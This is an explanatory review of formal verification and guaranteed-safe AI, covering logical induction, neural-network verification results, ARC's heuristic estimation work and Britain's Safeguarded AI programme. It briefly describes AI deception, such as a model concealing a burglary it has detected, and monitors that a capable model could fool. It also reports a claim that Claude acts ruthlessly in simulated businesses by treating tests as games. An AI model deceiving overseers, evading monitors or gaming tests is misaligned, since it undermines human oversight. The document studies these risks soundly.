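Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Self-reference still limits such a system. Let L be the statement "the system gives L a probability below ½", and suppose the system had exact access to its own probabilities. If it gave L a probability below ½, L would be true, and the system should give it probability 1. If it gave L ½ or more, L would be false, and the system should give it probability 0. Christiano and colleagues avoid this contradiction by giving the system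 access to its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly. It can then give L a probability of exactly ½ without ruling out that the value is slightly lower. But Fallenstein and Soares report that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs.

The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* list another response, *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the market kept pricing a recognisable series of theorems at 50 cents, a trader could buy shares in them all and profit without limit, so the prices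 have to rise.

The same requirement makes the system learn to trust its later prices without having to prove that its future judgement is sound. If a statement's price today were regularly well below the price the system expected for it next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. However, the guarantee holds only in the long run and does not limit how wrong the prices can be on any particular day. In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of verifiers, an estimate with only this kind of guarantee would fall below the level they require for strong guarantees.

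*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, to which Löb's theorem does not directly apply. The first result concerns an agent that chooses all its future actions in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way unmodified and do equally well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision that it could not predict.

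Demski and colleagues have to assume that an agent that makes each decision separately coordinates well with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1, so it chooses red even though choosing green twice would pay more. Such an agent might have good reason to modify itself. The theorem excludes cases like this through an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try to replace it with more realistic assumptions, but describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its goals, whether or not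 those goals are safe.

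## Formal results about neural networks

Rice's theorem limits verifiers that have to handle every possible program, but a trained neural network does a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its inputs have a fixed size, there are only finitely many of them, so an exhaustive search could settle any exactly stated question about its outputs. That search would usually take far too long, and some of the most important questions have no exact statement.

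### Bounding a network's output

Most proofs about trained networks concern local robustness. A network that labels images is locally robust around an image if every image within a small distance, called the radius, gets the same label. To prove this, a verifier works out limits on what each neuron can output.

For example, let x be a change in the brightness of a photograph, from −1 to 1. A tiny network has two neurons,

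a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

and labels the photograph "stop sign" if the score 1.5 − a − b is above 0. The original photograph has x = 0 and a score of 1.5. We want to prove that no change in brightness within the range alters the label.

1. Interval bounds give each neuron a lowest and highest value. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing.
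2. Now split the range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5.
3. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The label never changes.

Step 1 failed because it allowed a and b to both be 1, which can't happen for any value of x. Branch-and-bound can rule out such impossible combinations by splitting the problem into cases. It computes bounds for each case, splits any case the bounds don't settle, and stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It commonly splits a case by whether a particular neuron is zero or positive. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the method is practical only if good bounds settle most of them early.

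The best verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. In the example, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, and the verifier doesn't need a split.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers, and it solved 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

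| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability in a region of states | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
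| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label within a small radius | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The largest network had a perfect score, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The people who proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could prove. The percentages therefore depend partly on how hard the proposers made the problems.

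The competition also shows that a highly accurate network can be fragile. Two of its three traffic-sign networks classified more than 95% of ordinary German test signs correctly. In 45 robustness problems about the three networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no verifier proved any of the properties.

Unlike Lean, these verifiers have no small kernel that checks their proofs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another team finds a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and nobody has established whether all of them are right. Another, SobolBox, searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports a proof if none of those it finds breaks the rule. Its developer describes these reports as unsound, yet SobolBox received full marks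 on two sets of problems.

Two researchers had Claude write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust that code. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require proofs that others can check.

### What "the label does not change" leaves out

The pictures in the transformer problems each have 3,072 colour values. If each value can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, and a single proof covers all of them.

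However, the proof covers only slight variations on one picture from a test set. It does not cover the next photograph a car takes, or the same sign in the rain or from another angle. One set of problems allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Some competition problems cover a whole range of situations, as certificates for controllers do, but they mostly involve small networks with a handful of inputs.

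A robustness proof also cannot show that the label is right, so somebody has to supply the correct one. Networks that are easier to verify are often less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One network, trained for a radius of 2/255, labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% keep the correct label throughout that radius. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

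Finally, many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds them. Rounding can move a score that is very close to the boundary to the other side. Bentley's binary search had a similar problem, since it was correct only for unlimited integers.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of very small transformers across all their inputs. The 151 models, with about 8,000 parameters each, were trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They were right 99.92% of the time on average. The aim was to prove a limit for each model without trying all 16.8 million possible inputs.

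The researchers used mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's internal numbers what procedure it has learned. These models give more attention to larger numbers in the input, then copy whichever number receives the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Given the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the model gives 40 about 12 times as much attention as 38 and outputs 40.

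Each proof combines a calculation on one model's parameters with a general theorem that the result of the calculation is never higher than the model's true accuracy. A poor explanation of the model can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
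|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's parts separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second strategy gives a proof about four million times shorter than the first, with a guarantee less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Across the strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

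The guarantees weaken because every explanation leaves something out. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and the explanation predicts each part's effect on the final score to within 1 point. A proof has to allow for all 100 errors pointing the same way, for a total error of 100 points. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10. A network whose right answer leads by 30 points would then almost always be correct, but the proof would fail. Gross and colleagues identify these "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. In larger networks, the errors can build up through many more parts.

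*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method, and treats it as a way to grade explanations of networks. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. For this purpose, the guarantee does not have to be strong enough for safety.

### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest accepting a weaker standard than proof where the errors have no structure to exploit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on such a standard for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes its basic rule, which is to treat two quantities as independent unless somebody gives an argument that they are not. For the 100 errors, the rule gives an estimate of about 10 points instead of 100.

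The standard is meant for facts that may have no short proof. For example, finding exactly how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors could mean factoring about a billion numbers, but the natural estimate is half. ARC accepts that such estimates can be wrong. It assumes, as a working hypothesis, that whenever one is badly wrong, somebody could point out a reason and use it to correct the estimate.

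The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies the idea to rare disasters. Suppose an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately. If somebody then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises a millionfold to 10⁻¹², whereas a valid proof never needs this kind of revision.

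ARC also rules out estimators that assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, an ordinary statistician concludes that it nearly always does. ARC's estimator counts only those hundred unless it has an explanation that covers the rest. Without one, its estimate can be terrible. The rule is meant for AI systems that might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. ARC calls methods that follow it "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the word.

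In 2025 ARC organised its work around a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for every type of network, there is a mechanistic method that, given a suitable explanation of the network, estimates its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and people need not be able to understand it. In an early version, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

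ARC has proved a result of this kind for untrained networks with random parameters. For a single neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z follows the standard bell curve, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling 10,000 values would typically leave an error of about 0.006. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to whole networks by calculating averages, variances and more complicated correlations one layer at a time. For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, sampling takes more computing time than this method by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The theorem covers neurons whose outputs are polynomials. In experiments with max(0, z) neurons, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method was in some cases more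 than 100 times better than sampling.

This theorem bounds only the average error over all random choices of parameters. It doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network, and training makes parameters far from random. Good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models", according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The existing methods also break down as the number of layers grows. In earlier experiments on transformers with one to four layers, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than the best methods that didn't use the internals.

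Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

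### How far this is from honesty

The most capable current models are more than a hundred million times larger than the models that find the largest of four numbers, if we take Christiano's figure of trillions of parameters. For some properties, the amount of computation a proof would need is the only obstacle. Suppose we want to prove that a chatbot never prints a certain password. A program can check any output for the password, so the property has an exact definition. But if the chatbot's vocabulary has 100,000 words and word parts, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 words or word parts long, and no known method covers them all for a model of that size. A short, verified filter that blocks the password would give the same guarantee with much less computation.

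Honesty has no such definition. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes an example from ARC's earlier work, in which an AI predicts what a security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may correctly predict normal footage while something inside it represents the burglary. An honest AI would report the burglary, but nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out what a network "knows" from its internal numbers. Even if we had unlimited computing power and recorded the model's answer to every possible prompt, we could not say which answers were honest. Developers could instead try to prove that a model's answers match a list of known facts, but this would be a theorem about accuracy. An honest model can be mistaken, and a model can be accurate about everything on the list while being deceptive about everything else.

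These results therefore fall short of a proof of honesty mainly because we lack a formal definition of honesty, and even with one, a proof would take an enormous amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked mostly on reducing the computation. *Competing with sampling* assumes a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output, and notes that a cleverer model could fool it. ARC hopes that good explanations will eventually help with the definition too. If we knew why a model's answers were accurate in training, we might notice when it produced an answer for some other reason. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, says that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

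## The Safeguarded AI programme in Britain, 2024 to 2026

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is a public funder modelled on DARPA, but with a civilian remit. Dalrymple designed the programme and directed it until 2026, and it is due to end in late 2027. In the programme's first two years, ARIA cancelled one of the three parts, redirected another and stopped counting on the international agreement that Dalrymple had hoped the programme would lead to.

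### The Open Agency Architecture

The programme grew out of a plan that Dalrymple posted online in December 2022 under the name davidad. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked how an AI system could help end the period of greatest danger from AI without creating worse dangers of its own. His answer was to separate three jobs: modelling the world, planning with the model, and acting. People would have to understand the model, but not the planner. The plan relied on four hypotheses:

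1. AI can help to build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that a group of people fully understands.
2. People can describe a set of features of possible futures such that humanity will probably survive if none of them occurs.
3. A verified checker can put reliable bounds on how an AI performs in the model, and developers can have such a checker soon enough to want to switch to it.
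4. Developers can limit how far ahead a capable system plans, so that it does not lock in one future for good.

Dalrymple found all four plausible. He expected that if one was false, developers would discover this before they deployed anything, which would make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The third hypothesis includes a deadline. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple recalled estimating that the work would take 5 to 10 years. Many people thought this was far too short, and the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy told him it would take 30 to 60 years.

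Commenters on the 2022 post pointed out that it is hard to make a world model cautious enough to expose every harmful plan without also ruling out every useful one. One commenter argued that if such a balance is possible, someone should be able to show it in a toy example, and reported that Dalrymple agreed.

Dalrymple also wrote that he would prefer to trust AIs as "virtuous moral agents" rather than treat them as dangerous machinery, but he feared that nobody would learn how to build such AIs in time. He therefore saw containment as a stopgap from the start, so his later change of view was less of a reversal than it seems.

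### The gatekeeper and the hoped-for agreement

Dalrymple published the programme's founding thesis in February 2024. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" followed in May and credits a meeting at Bletchley with bringing its coalition together.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the central idea a gatekeeper. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI models help experts to write a world model and a safety specification, and people review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
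2. Developers train a neural network for one task, such as balancing a power grid, and adjust it so that it is easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit in every starting condition the world model allows.
4. A small, verified program checks the proof, and the network goes into use only if the proof is valid.

One sample specification requires a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To apply this to a power grid, we would compare two versions of the same day, with the same weather and equipment faults, one in which the AI controls the grid and one in which it does nothing. The harm doesn't count if a storm cuts off a patient's ventilator in both versions, but it does if the AI cuts off a patient who would otherwise have kept power, even if it saves a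 hundred others. An AI that never acts meets the specification, so usefulness has to be a separate requirement.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, and aimed each at a common doubt about the approach.

| Area | Doubt it was meant to answer | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it |
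| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete with ordinary AI | Cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it | Redirected it to cybersecurity in 2026 |

The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's "most aspirational" hope was that the demonstration would persuade scientists around the world that people could get what they needed from advanced AI even if they used it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Governments and companies might then agree to limit its use to such systems.

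For such an agreement to hold, he wrote, the world would have to become safe enough to lift the restriction in less than 15 years, and the restricted systems would have to yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Under those conditions, his simplified model had a cooperative Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone. According to ARIA, a later version of the thesis added ideas for working with other countries, such as joint workshops and coordinated funding.

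At the lower limit, the agreement would require competitors to give up 95% of AI's value for up to 15 years. They would accept this only if they were seriously afraid of the alternative. A demonstration on a power grid could show only that a safer option existed, and would not make them more afraid.

### The £18 million grant

Nearly a third of the budget was for the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated 25 June, offered £18 million to a single British non-profit, which had to have world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole task was to keep its decisions in the service of humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed funding commitments of at least £3.6 million from other sources. They had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones,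 which suggests that ARIA expected the organisation to be at least as hard to get right as the research. According to ARIA, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the GS AI paper, was to support the effort as scientific director.

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple describes telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, shortly before the deadline, that they would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

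Dalrymple's reason was that, for a year, every leading model had been more capable than he had predicted. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would do better to improve the tools those models could use.

*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a community newsletter that reported the cancellation before ARIA's interview appeared, expressed some doubt about this explanation. Its writer agreed that commercial models would probably acquire the skills, but thought Dalrymple would have expected this, given his firm belief in rapid AI progress. The writer speculated that ARIA had instead become nervous about giving so much money to a new organisation whose incentives would be hard to control, though ARIA should have foreseen that problem too.

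Dalrymple's prediction that nobody would win fits either explanation, that the work had lost its value or that the applicants had not met ARIA's demanding conditions. The newsletter offers no evidence for its guess, and AI has since progressed rapidly in proving theorems and verifying code, which supports Dalrymple's stated reason.

### A new director and a new thesis

ARIA next cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have built safeguarded products for physical systems such as power grids. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's overview page for the programme, says the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This aim assumed that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA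 considered extending a few.

In April 2026 Dalrymple announced that he was stepping down as director, though he stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him and published a new thesis in May. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change of direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went to the tools instead. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

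Cybersecurity comes first in the new plan. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet. HACMS had already shown that verified software could resist professional attackers, and ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led that programme.

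A verified firewall protects its owner whatever anybody else does, whereas the gatekeeper could make the world safe only if every organisation with enough computing power to be dangerous used one. The new plan is therefore much easier to carry out without international agreement, but it would also achieve less. It would provide proofs about software and equipment that AI might attack or help to design, and would not stop another group from running a dangerous AI without a gatekeeper.

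Ammann's thesis lists some open questions, including how much AI can help with formal methods, which "depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, which a proof checker cannot do for them. For some scientific models, such as those of climate or the economy, the new thesis suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness. This would be useful, but a consistent model can still be false, as Weyl pointed out to Hilbert.

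### Dalrymple's change of view

In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple maintains that the original plan was technically feasible. A superintelligent AI could work inside a secure container on problems with a provably unique answer, a safeguard against hidden messages that Ammann has also suggested. For example, engineers might ask for a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, so the engineers would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers to the specification, such as the smoothest shape and the most even curvature, until a proof could show that only one design was best.

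Dalrymple guesses that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly. He calls this a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% threshold in the 2024 thesis, which was a share of what unrestricted AI would be worth. If AI makes the economy much larger, mostly through tasks that nobody can specify so tightly, 5 to 12% of today's GDP could fall well below the threshold.

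Dalrymple no longer considers the international coordination feasible. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. He argues that Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect success that they no longer find an agreement to slow down attractive. Governments and companies also think a catastrophe is less likely than they did in 2024, so some of them would prefer to race even if everyone else were willing to stop. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public, because such an agreement would let both continue racing.

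This account adds to ARIA's. The Reuters report came after ARIA had cancelled the £18 million grant, so it probably had little to do with that decision, but may help explain why the 2026 thesis no longer relies on international agreement. The mathematics was also late for its original purpose. Dalrymple's forecast of 5 to 10 years meant between 2027 and 2032, but he now says a strategy for preventing dangerous superintelligence "would need to have been ready now". Nobody has yet shown whether the mathematics works at full scale.

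His other reason for leaving the old plan is that he now expects many AIs to be aligned. He cites experiments in which models trained on insecure computer code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training on any virtue should make them better in general. He also questions each new model to see whether it is becoming wise, and none impressed him until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70%, and he now puts it below 5%.

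The experiments support Dalrymple's first step better than his second. They show that bad behaviour can spread from one subject to others, and good behaviour may spread in the same way, but they do not establish that good behaviour will last when a very capable model has a strong incentive to cheat. His own conversations with models are weaker evidence, since models learn from human writing and may have become better at sounding wise. He accepts that he cannot pass this evidence on, and advises people to question the models for themselves. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, put it to him that each new generation of models has shown more sophisticated misbehaviour, which developers reduce but do not eliminate.

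Dalrymple replied that groups of AIs can contain such failures. Suppose 20 AIs decide things by majority vote, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least 11 do so on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 are copies of one model and share a flaw, they may all fail together, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple thinks that giving the copies different instructions is probably enough to prevent this, and that using models from different companies is better still. The second suggestion is more convincing, because a flaw acquired in training can affect every copy whatever its instructions. Dalrymple's own example is Claude, which he believes behaves ruthlessly in simulated businesses because Anthropic's training has taught it to treat tests as games.

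Dalrymple still sees a use for formal proof. He expects some AIs to go rogue and hopes the aligned ones will form a coalition against them. To cooperate, the aligned AIs would need to prove things to each other, and he now expects AIs to be the main users of the tools that ARIA is funding.

### What the programme had produced by December 2026

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, according to its mid-2026 *Safeguarded AI* page. Their shared task was to define a language in which people and AIs could write world models, specifications and proofs for many kinds of system. This is difficult because different sciences use different mathematics. A power grid, for example, has voltages that change continuously, switches that are either open or closed, and demand that is partly random, and a proof about the whole grid has to combine the mathematics of all three.

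The theorists were due to hand over a full specification of the language to the software teams in September 2026. Dalrymple said in the interview that the document would be hundreds of pages long and was on schedule. In the autumn ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as the "intended output", although at least seven of the 22 projects had closed. No public version had appeared by early December, but the theorists may still have met the deadline, since it required only a handover to the software teams.

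The software meant to use this theory includes Kolm, a database that checks proofs. Kolm is supposed to reject any theorem that arrives without a valid proof. It would check proofs piece by piece while thousands of AI agents worked on them, so that one agent could build on another's result without rechecking everything. Kolm is also meant to accept theorems that Lean has already checked. This would save a lot of work, but Kolm would inherit any mistake in Lean's kernel, such as the one that came to light in July 2026. Dalrymple described Kolm as very early code, and it had no announced release by December. ARIA's schedule allows until August or September 2027 to finish the tools.

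ARIA also pays for work on existing software. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) reports that the programme has funded Automerge for a year. Automerge lets people edit separate copies of the same data and merges their changes, and many AI agents working on one large proof would need something similar. Kleppmann's new centre has a further £2.4 million from a sister programme at ARIA to study how AI agents could prove claims to each other without revealing commercial secrets. For example, a supplier's agent might prove that a factory had used a particular process. Kleppmann anticipates the objection that cryptography proves only relations between numbers, much like the problem Dickson raised about proofs and physical machines.

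For one of the programme's applications, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The team is now working with industrial partners. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* says the company is "excited about" adding probabilistic proofs of safety to its software, so these are still an aim.

The cybersecurity work has hardly begun. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams to build verified software and teams to attack it. In December, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the winners "in the coming months". By then it had also opened a second, rolling call for software teams, which will work in eight-week periods and hand each verified system to a central group of attackers. The programme had not publicly demonstrated an AI system in real use with a quantitative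 safety guarantee, but its original schedule did not require one before the end of 2027.

### The people behind provably safe AI

The field is small, and the same people often propose the ideas, manage the money and do the research. Dalrymple was lead author of the GS AI paper while he directed the programme, and his successor and the programme's scientific director were co-authors. Another co-author, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, leads one of the theory projects. ARIA requires anyone with a conflict of interest to withdraw from decisions about an applicant. That rule deals with favouritism but doesn't bring in people who doubt the approach.

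Several of the other authors have turned to more conventional verification. Tegmark worked on the vericoding benchmark. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library that Clark Barrett helped to start, which is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. One of Barrett's colleagues on that project works at Atlas Computing, which was originally intended to house Dalrymple's 2022 plan, according to the Alignment Forum's *Open Agency Architecture*.

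In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit based in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability was too high. This guardrail would serve the same purpose as the gatekeeper in GS AI, but it would rely on a trained model's estimate, whereas the gatekeeper would require a proof or a sound bound.

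The writer has also considered dropping "guaranteed" from the newsletter's title, and prefers to think of formal methods as one slice of Swiss cheese, a layer of protection with holes that other layers have to cover. In the same issue, the writer praises Theorem, a start-up that combines proofs with automated tests, and estimates that such tests give 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. The writer also warns that the current investment in formal methods will not improve AI safety by default, and expects most of the new mathematics companies to move into checking commercial software.
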